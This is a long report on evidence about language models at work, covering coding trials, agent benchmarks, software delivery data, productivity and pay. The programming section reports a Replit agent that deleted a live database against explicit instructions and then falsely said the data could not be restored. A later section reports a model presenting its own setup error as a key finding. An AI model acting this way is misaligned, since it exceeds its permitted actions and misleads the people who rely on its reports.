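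Satisfaction surveys mostly show contented users. Most users in Pew's survey said chatbots helped their productivity. Korst and Puntoni found in 2024 that business users were still pleased with generative AI, but less amazed by it than the year before. The share of leaders who used it at least weekly rose from 37% in 2023 to 72% in 2024 and 82% in 2025. Programmers have kept using chatbots even as their trust in the answers has fallen.

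These surveys count a chatbot's current users, so they miss people who tried it and gave up. Cancelled subscriptions would show how many there are. Total revenue can't, because it stays flat whether a company keeps all its subscribers or loses a million and gains a million others.

### Falling short or adapting slowly

The disappointment may mean that chatbots are too unreliable for much of the work companies bought them for, or that companies need years to reorganise around any important technology. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) takes the second view and compares AI with steam engines and semiconductors, which produced much of their value only after companies found ways to use them at scale. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that comparison, and someone could make it just as easily about a technology that never pays off.

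If slow adaptation is the main problem, returns should improve as companies gain experience. S&P Global's figures seem to show the opposite, because fewer organisations reported benefits in the year when many moved from experiments to regular use. But many of those organisations were new to generative AI, and they could have lowered the average even if every experienced company was doing better. Following the same companies for several years would avoid this problem.

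The answer probably also depends on the work. A company held up by slow approvals can fix that itself. But if a chatbot leaves deadlines out of its answers about pensions, the company will have to pay someone to check those answers even after it reorganises.

Companies could test the two readings fairly cheaply by rerunning projects they abandoned in 2024, replacing the old models with current ones and changing nothing else. If most now succeed, the old models were the main obstacle. If the new models give good answers but staff still don't use them, the obstacle is the organisation. If the answers are still wrong too often, Marcus has the better explanation.

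## What language models add to programming

Programmers can usually run a model's code and find out within minutes whether it works. This is a large part of why coding assistants spread so early. It is also why researchers have measured the effect of language models more closely in programming than in any other field. Early trials found that the models sped programmers up, a trial in 2025 found that they slowed some down, and by late 2026 agents were finishing whole tasks alone. It is much less clear how much these changes affect the people who use the software.

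### Why code suits these models

Suppose a shop needs a function that adds 20% tax to a price. A programmer can write a test that calls the function with £100 and fails unless the result is £120. Large projects have thousands of such tests, which run on every proposed change. An agent can also run the tests, read any error messages and try again before a person sees the code.

Tests also let an agent make several attempts and keep one that passes, but tests miss some errors. If 60% of an agent's attempts are right and the tests let through a fifth of the wrong ones, only 88% of the attempts that pass are right. More attempts don't raise that figure, because each new one has the same chance of being wrong and passing anyway. Better tests or a better model would raise it.

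Mistakes in code are also unusually easy to undo. Programmers keep every earlier version of a project, and an agent normally works on a separate copy, called a branch, that they can throw away. Programmers can also often judge the answers they get, for example by reading a sorting routine they asked for, whereas the man who asked about chloride could not tell that the answer was dangerous.

Tests also help in training. Reinforcement learning needs a reward that a computer can calculate, and passing a test can supply one, so developers can give a model a great deal of practice at programming. It is much harder for a computer to judge whether a letter to a bereaved customer is tactful.

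### Where the checks run out

Tests check that software does what it should, so they can miss behavior that nobody thought of and an attacker can exploit. A login page can accept every correct password, reject every wrong one, and still let in someone who types a fragment of database code into the name field. In July 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 coding tasks that each had a secure and an insecure solution, and the models chose the insecure one 45% of the time. Veracode sells tools that find such flaws, and the models it tested are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. But a flaw that breaks no test is still easy for both the model and the programmer to miss.

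Tests also don't show whether code will be easy to change later. An agent may copy a tax calculation into six places, and everything will work until the tax rate changes and someone updates only five of them. The Next Web describes a pattern in which code ships faster but its bugs appear later, and cites researchers who advise reviewing a model's code as one would a junior developer's.

The third weak point is live systems, where an action takes effect at once. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose tools let people make software by describing it. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. When he asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked and that the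 data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway and recovered the data.

The false answer about the backup could have done more harm than the deletion, because it nearly made the loss permanent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the incident unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Neither fix needs a more reliable model. An agent without access to the live database can't delete it, whatever it writes, whereas an instruction in the conversation only influences the model's next step.

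Most developers seem to keep agents away from live systems. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know, 61% to find bugs, and only 20% to release, run or repair live systems.

### What the trials found

The first trials found large gains. In 2022, Peng and colleagues asked 95 programmers to write a small web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, took 56% less time. The trial used a single, self-contained task that didn't involve working with existing code.

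Cui and colleagues then ran a much larger field trial at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed third company. They gave Copilot to a random selection of 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs and counted pull requests, which are changes a developer submits for colleagues to approve. Developers who used the tool completed about 26% more of them, with a wide 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more. According to *AI-driven Software Development* (2026), an overview of such research, Cui and colleagues stress how much the results depend on context. At Google, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) tested 96 engineers on one complex task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, again with a wide margin.

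METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, got the opposite result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) followed 16 developers through 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developers could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

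The developers didn't notice the slowdown. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. If a task took 100 minutes without AI, they thought it took 80 minutes with AI, when it actually took 119. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted about 61 minutes.

These results conflict less than they seem to. METR's developers knew their code so well that a model could add little, and they had to review and correct its suggestions to meet high standards. Many of the developers in the company trial had less experience. That trial also counted changes rather than hours, so anyone who split the same work into smaller pieces would have looked more productive. The slowdown applies to old models and an unusual group, but the finding that developers misjudged their own speed will probably hold up better. It is a reason to distrust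 surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers, and 47 new ones. Across more than 800 tasks, AI cut completion time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

METR calls these figures an unreliable signal, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had left out tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

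Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves 25 hours out of 100. If the developer leaves out of the experiment three of the five tasks where AI helps, the measured saving is 10 hours out of 70, or 14%. METR therefore thinks its estimates of the time saved are probably too low. Some errors are harder to assess, because developers who left an agent running while they did something else found it difficult to say how long a task had taken.

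The refusals are evidence that developers value the tools, but not of how much time the tools save, since developers in METR's first group misjudged that. Other estimates from the same period have the same weakness because they rely on workers' own judgments. O'Reilly reports that 132 Anthropic engineers put their own productivity gain at 50%. VibecodedThis's *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* reports that technical workers told METR that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable.

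Comparing developers who use AI with those who don't is getting harder. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, put the share of developers using AI coding tools at 92.7% in early 2026, so companies now tend to compare heavy users with light ones. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or a return to fixed tasks that developers don't choose.

### What agents can do in late 2026

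Nobody has a good figure for the share of all code that AI writes. METR cites an estimate that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 4% of changes saved on GitHub, the largest host of software projects, in early 2026. That estimate covers only one product and misses code that people pasted from a chatbot or saved under their own names. Google's chief executive said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. None of these figures measures usefulness, because a model that writes 500 lines where 50 would do increases AI's share.

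In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that models can already write correct code and that tests should now measure whether a project's maintainer would merge it into the project. They work at Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains how an earlier version of the benchmark was graded. The agent works alone on one reported problem in a real project. Its change must pass hidden tests and is also marked against a maintainer's checklist, which covers whether it breaks anything else and follows the project's conventions.

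Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In Anthropic's comparison the following month, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%. The problems are deliberately hard, so maintainers would presumably accept more of the model's routine work. Still, a company that merged such changes without reading them would take on a lot of code that its own programmers would have sent back.

The newest figures from real work are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for inference code, which runs a finished model for its users.

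That gap probably exists because inference code is harder to write than a report on a training run. Ease of checking doesn't explain it, because engineers can measure whether the code gives the right output and how fast it runs, so it should be at least as easy to test as the report. An agent can see from a test that its code has failed, but it still needs to be able to fix the problem.

OpenAI sells agents and is reporting on its own staff, who choose which tasks to hand over. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement if staff have been handing over harder tasks as their trust grows, but overstates it if they have learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

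An agent that fails more than half the time can still save time when its failures are easy to spot. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person starts from scratch whenever the agent fails. The agent then saves time on average if it succeeds more than one time in six.

| Agent's success rate | Expected time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
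| 25% | 2 hours 45 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 46% | 2 hours 7 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 79% | 1 hour 8 minutes | 1 hour 52 minutes |

Using the agent saves time whenever its success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the time the task would take by hand, which here is one in six. This calculation assumes that checking catches every failure, and it ignores the agent's price, which can be high. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000.

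### How much survives review and delivery

When developers write more code, their company has more to approve and release. *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the increase led Spotify to review its quality controls and change how it tests software, monitors it and reverses bad releases. If the number of changes doubles, a company has to halve the share that cause faults to keep its service as dependable as before. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes similar pressure on reviewers in a report from JetBrains, which makes programming tools.

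For most teams, the extra code has not led to faster delivery. *Don't Panic* (Meiss, 2026) quotes figures from 28 million runs on CircleCI, a service that automatically builds and tests software for other companies. Activity rose by 59% in a year overall, but by only 4% at the median team and not at all in the bottom quarter. A small group of very active teams accounted for nearly all of the growth.

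*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, from CircleCI's newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026), has newer data, from August 2026. The main versions of projects were passing their tests more often after a five-year low, and teams were fixing failures sooner. But since the first quarter, daily activity had grown by 40% on branches, where developers work on unfinished changes, compared with 17% on the main version.

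This can lengthen waiting times. Under Little's law, a rule from the study of queues, the average time an item spends in a system equals the number of items in it divided by the number that leave per week. A team with 100 unfinished changes that completes 100 a week takes one week per change on average. If it has 140 unfinished changes and completes 117 a week, it delivers more in total, but each change takes about 1.2 weeks. This example is only an illustration, because CircleCI's data count activity rather than unfinished changes.

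Other vendors' records show a similar pattern. Jellyfish's *The State of AI in Software Engineering Report* (2026), which covers more than 130,000 developers at 670 companies, concludes that faster coding isn't turning into faster delivery. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* (2025) reported that developers completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more changes, while delivery stayed flat. That is about 64% more changes per task, which is a good reason not to treat the number of changes as a measure of output. All these companies sell products for managing software delivery and benefit if customers worry about it, but their data at least don't depend on developers' memories.

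*The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), from Google's research programme DORA, relies on a 2025 survey that asked developers how their teams release software. Nearly 5,000 people answered. Respondents who used AI more tended to report better code and more releases. AI use was linked most strongly with respondents' own effectiveness and second most strongly with instability, meaning releases that fail or need rework. Google suggests that faster coding overwhelms the people and systems that check the code. It also describes a "verification tax", the effort of auditing generated code that closely resembles correct code.

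The survey didn't measure these effects in hours, so Google's conclusion that developers gain more time than they lose to instability doesn't follow from the order of the effects. A team might report slightly less stability and still lose a week to one bad release.

In the report's worked example, a company with $100 million in revenue releases six extra features a year. A third of them succeed, and each success adds 0.5% to revenue, for a total of about $1 million. Meanwhile, the company's releases rise from 50 to 56 a year, and the share that fail rises from 5% to 6%. If each failure means four hours of downtime at $100,000 an hour, the yearly cost of downtime rises from $1 million to about $1.34 million, which cancels roughly a third of the new revenue. Google invented these numbers to explain its calculator, which also counts a much larger saving from not having to hire more developers.

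Google expects the instability to be temporary while teams learn and improve their testing. The recovery in builds that CircleCI recorded supports this, but its delivery figures don't yet. Some developers also report smaller gains than before. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Only 28% noticed clearly less friction in their work than before AI, and engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did.

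Developers may have got used to the tools and stopped counting the time they save, so the fall doesn't prove that AI is helping less. I think the records of builds and releases deserve more weight than either year's answers. Judging by those records, a typical team seems to have gained little in delivery so far, while a few teams have gained a great deal.

### What developers trust models with

Developers' trust in AI output depends heavily on whether they can check it. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* asked 14,304 people how much they trust it at work.

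| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |

Stack Overflow adds up the answers that express some trust to get 87%, and compares this with 31% the year before. But the answer options seem to have changed. A developer who reads every line before using it could have said "no" to trusting AI in 2025 and picked the top row in 2026 without changing their mind.

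Two other comparisons suggest a smaller improvement. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that trust in the accuracy of AI-generated code fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. A common complaint in 2025 was that the code was almost, but not quite, right. In May 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) found that 47% of users strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents, down from 57% in its previous annual survey. The share who strongly agreed that security was a barrier fell from 56% to 44%.

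The respondents are not typical of all programmers. Our World in Data points out that they choose to take part and that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list. This could bias the totals in either direction, but it is less likely to explain why so many more respondents trust output they can verify than trust AI with important decisions.

### Work without automatic tests

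Other work shares some of these advantages, but seldom all of them. An editor can undo a bad paragraph but cannot run a program to check whether it is true. A lawyer can look up a case in a minute but has to read it to see whether it supports the argument. Someone who takes the wrong medicine may be unable to undo the effects.

Evidence from programming suggests that models help less where people haven't written their standards down as tests. In METR's first trial, developers lost time on mature projects with high standards, and maintainers turn down code that works. The low success rate on inference code shows that other factors matter too. Models trained on checkable problems may also get better at other problems, though the UK AI Security Institute's comparison found no clear gain on medical conversations.

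Companies can make some other work more like programming by adding automatic checks. A firm that answers pension questions could list the deadlines that each kind of answer must mention and have a program reject any reply that omits one. That would catch one of the costliest omissions in Saturn's test. Someone would have to write the list and update it whenever the rules change, much as programmers maintain their tests, and the check would not help with questions nobody had foreseen.

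## Measured gains in other work

Economists made their first large measurement of chatbots at work in customer support, because a company can count the issues each employee resolves. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 support staff at a company that introduced an assistant in stages. During live chats, the assistant suggested replies that staff could use or ignore. Staff with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues an hour. Novices gained most, while the most experienced staff became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. The assistant had been trained on past chats, including those of the best staff, so it could suggest to beginners what good colleagues already did.

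Experiments on single tasks found larger gains. In 2023, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing jobs, such as press releases. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders marked their work 18% higher. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published the same year by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reported an experiment with 758 management consultants. On 18 tasks about developing a new product, those with GPT-4 completed 12% more, worked 25% faster and got marks about 40% higher.

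The consultants did worse with GPT-4 on one further task, in which they used a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. About 84% of those without AI got it right, and the share was 19 percentage points lower among those with AI. The researchers had designed the task so that the spreadsheet alone would mislead the model. The result therefore shows that skilled people may follow a model's wrong answer, but not how often such tasks come up in their work.

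All these models are now very old. Two field experiments published in 2025 also used old models, but they came closer to ordinary work. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked 776 Procter & Gamble employees to propose solutions to the company's product problems. Individuals with AI wrote proposals about as good as those from two-person teams without it. Experts scored the proposals, but the experiment did not test whether the products would sell.

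For *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues studied 7,137 office workers at 66 companies, randomly giving some of them an assistant built into their email and writing software. After three months, those who used it were spending about two fewer hours a week on email. The researchers could not detect any change in the amount or kind of other work people did. Several of them work for Microsoft, which sells the assistant.

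### The same model on physics and on office work

Models can now do some expert work alone. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems supplied by specialists. A world expert could solve most of them in about a day or less. One problem is to find the spacing of the main disturbances at a certain height in a fluid flowing over a flat plate, which requires setting up a simulation, running it and measuring the result. Every problem has an answer that a program can check and that is hard to guess.

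GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of the 50 problems for less than $3 each on average. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the experts then found mistakes in their own solutions. Without web search it solved 46, and it wrongly rejected two of the others as impossible. Each model attempted the set only once in each condition, so the test can't show whether GPT-6 Astra would succeed every time. With 50 problems, the score of 49 is also consistent with a true success rate as low as 89%.

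With web search, GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. The wording was slightly imprecise, and the solution did not strictly follow the terms of the question. No other developer's model solved it either.

Chandra and colleagues point out that a concrete calculation comes late in physics research. Someone must first build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into a calculation. In their experience, which they offer as an impression rather than a measurement, agents are poor at changing direction when a problem proves too hard, and the new problems they propose focus on uninteresting details.

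The research group Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own work, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would, its own Google account and one attempt per task. Staff had written a list of requirements for each task, and if a model met all of them, Epoch could hand the task over to it.

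GPT-6 Astra, the model that solved 49 physics problems, met 65% of the requirements on average, as did Claude Fable 5.1. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) consider this a failure because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

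That mistake is harder to catch than a wrong number because the program ran and the percentage was presumably correct. To notice it, a reader would have to ask why the runs were empty, a question a supervisor expects an experienced researcher to ask first.

Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had difficulty identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that a model may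 not be a reliable reviewer of its own work.

This is a small test at one unusual employer, whose staff set the standard, but models already meet that standard on some tasks. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and the group now partly automates that step.

### Freelance projects and professional documents

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* covers a much wider range of work. It has 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, from architectural plans to video advertisements. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare each model's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

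When the test launched in 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better models probably account for much of the rise, but the testers also raised the spending limit from $30 a project to $150 for Fable 5 and added a second agent that criticised each draft until the first one improved it. Anthropic has released stronger models since.

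Some of the failures looked good. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and had no surface textures. This was noticeable only in the 3D file. An automatic judge tried by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. The automatic judge had matched human judges on the older models used to adjust it, so checks on AI work may need adjusting again with each new model.

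OpenAI's GDPval tests models on tasks that professionals in 44 occupations supply from their work, such as a legal brief or a financial spreadsheet. Other experts compare the model's version with a person's without knowing which is which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. The same model succeeded on only 2.5% of projects in the Remote Labor Index.

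The main reason is probably the kind of work. GDPval tasks mostly involve making documents, spreadsheets and slides from supplied files. Many freelance projects need video, sound or 3D software, which models use poorly. GDPval also leaves out the work of deciding what to produce. Hong and colleagues' test included more of that work, and models did worse on it.

### Where models do best

In most of these results, models do best when the instructions define a good answer and someone can check it, and worse when the models must decide what matters.

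| Test | What the model must produce | How judges mark it | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval | A number | A program compares it with the known answer | 98% correct |
| Agents' Last Exam | The result of a long professional task | Against outcomes that can be verified | 45.9% passed |
| GDPval | A document or similar file | Experts compare it with a person's | 70.9% as good or better (2025) |
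| Remote Labor Index | Everything a client ordered | Experts ask whether a client would accept it | 15.8% accepted |
| Epoch's own work | Research, graphics and data tools | Against the standard for employees | No task met it |

The second row doesn't fit the pattern well. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks from 55 kinds of business, all with outcomes that testers can verify, yet the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed fewer than half. Its average score was 77.4%, so it often got most of a task right but missed something. Verifiable outcomes don't help an agent much if it can't run the same checks while it works, and long tasks have more requirements to miss.

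On the Remote Labor Index, models succeeded about as often on projects that had taken people many hours as on short ones, so length alone doesn't explain the failures. Current models still fail at transcribing music, which is fairly quick for a trained person, but may take only minutes to make a piece of digital art that takes a person hours.

Other exceptions are tasks where AI succeeded although no program can verify that the result is good. The first successes on the Remote Labor Index included logos, advertising images and sound effects, and the product proposals at Procter & Gamble had no right answer either. But a client can judge a logo at a glance and ask for another, and a logo can be good in many different ways, whereas a physics problem usually has one correct answer. Success in practice may depend on how easily a person can recognise a good result, whether or not a computer can.

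As with coding agents, a model can save time on work it can't finish alone. An Epoch AI researcher might reject a model's report but keep its list of possible experiments, because an expert can quickly read ten ideas and discard nine. This approach fails when the faults are hard to see. In an earlier test at Epoch AI, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked acceptable but had so many stylistic and factual problems that the researcher would have preferred to start again.

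### Why national productivity may barely move

A large gain on one task is a small gain over a whole week when people use AI for little of that week, as with the executives who used it for only 1.5 hours. The average gain is smaller still when it includes workers who don't use chatbots. In a survey from late 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that American users thought they had saved 5.4% of their working hours, which came to 1.4% across all workers.

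Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) applies the same reasoning to the whole American economy:

productivity gain ≈ share of work affected × average cost saving on that work

He assumed that AI could affect about a fifth of work, and that within ten years employers would find it worth using for 23% of that fifth, or 4.6% of all work. Early experiments, including those on customer support and writing, suggested labour savings of about 27%. Because companies also pay for buildings and machines, this lowers the total cost of the affected work by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over a decade, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in national statistics.

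The inputs are now more outdated than the method, because agents can finish tasks that the chatbots in those experiments could not attempt. If employers used AI for 20% of all work and cut the cost of that work by 30%, the same formula would give 6%. The formula also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, which could matter more than cheaper office work.

An average can also hide large gains in a few fields. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. They expect the effects to concentrate in areas such as chip design and biology, and built their own benchmark around those. Their benchmark is a reasonable way to follow the best models, but it can't show how much the average worker gains.

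Measured productivity is output divided by hours worked, so saved time raises it only if output rises or recorded hours fall. Similarly, saved time raises profit only through extra sales or lower wages. A teacher who plans lessons faster, for example, may instead spend the extra time checking whether pupils wrote their own essays.

### What happened to pay in Denmark

The most careful evidence on pay comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records of earnings and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could affect, such as accounting, teaching and software development. Users reported saving an average of 3% of their time. To estimate the effect on pay, they used difference-in-differences, which compares how pay changed in two groups, such as workers whose employers encouraged chatbots and workers whose employers didn't.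 If the two groups' pay would otherwise have moved in parallel, any gap that opens after chatbots arrive is their effect.

An earlier version of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and ruled out effects larger than 1%. The newest version rules out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. The wider limit reflects a less precise estimate, not a larger effect. The result was the same for heavy users, for people who reported large gains and for workplaces that had invested heavily.

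This doesn't contradict the reported time savings. If a tenth of a 3% gain reached workers as higher pay, their earnings would rise by 0.3%, too little for the study to detect. Employers have little reason to pass on more unless workers can take their new skills to a rival, and pay agreements often last for years. The savings are also workers' own estimates, and estimates of this kind were badly wrong in METR's first programming trial.

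The Danish data stop around the end of 2024, before most companies had agents that could complete long tasks, so they are weak evidence about pay in 2026. Humlum and Vestergaard report that workers are taking on new tasks and some are moving to different occupations, but that these changes haven't yet affected pay.

American evidence is more mixed. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found higher earnings in occupations more exposed to language models and little effect on unemployment. It also cites a study of payroll records by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs fell by about 6% between late 2022 and mid-2025, while employment among older workers in the same jobs rose. The declines occurred where AI replaced tasks rather than helped people do them.

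Other causes, such as higher interest rates and a slump in hiring at technology companies, could account for some of the American decline, and the Danish study found no comparable effect in early-career jobs. But a study of earnings among people who already have jobs could miss a drop in hiring, because employers can stop hiring beginners without changing anyone's pay. The support experiment would have suggested more hiring of beginners, since the assistant helped novices most, although an employer whose beginners learn faster might instead decide that it needs fewer people altogether.
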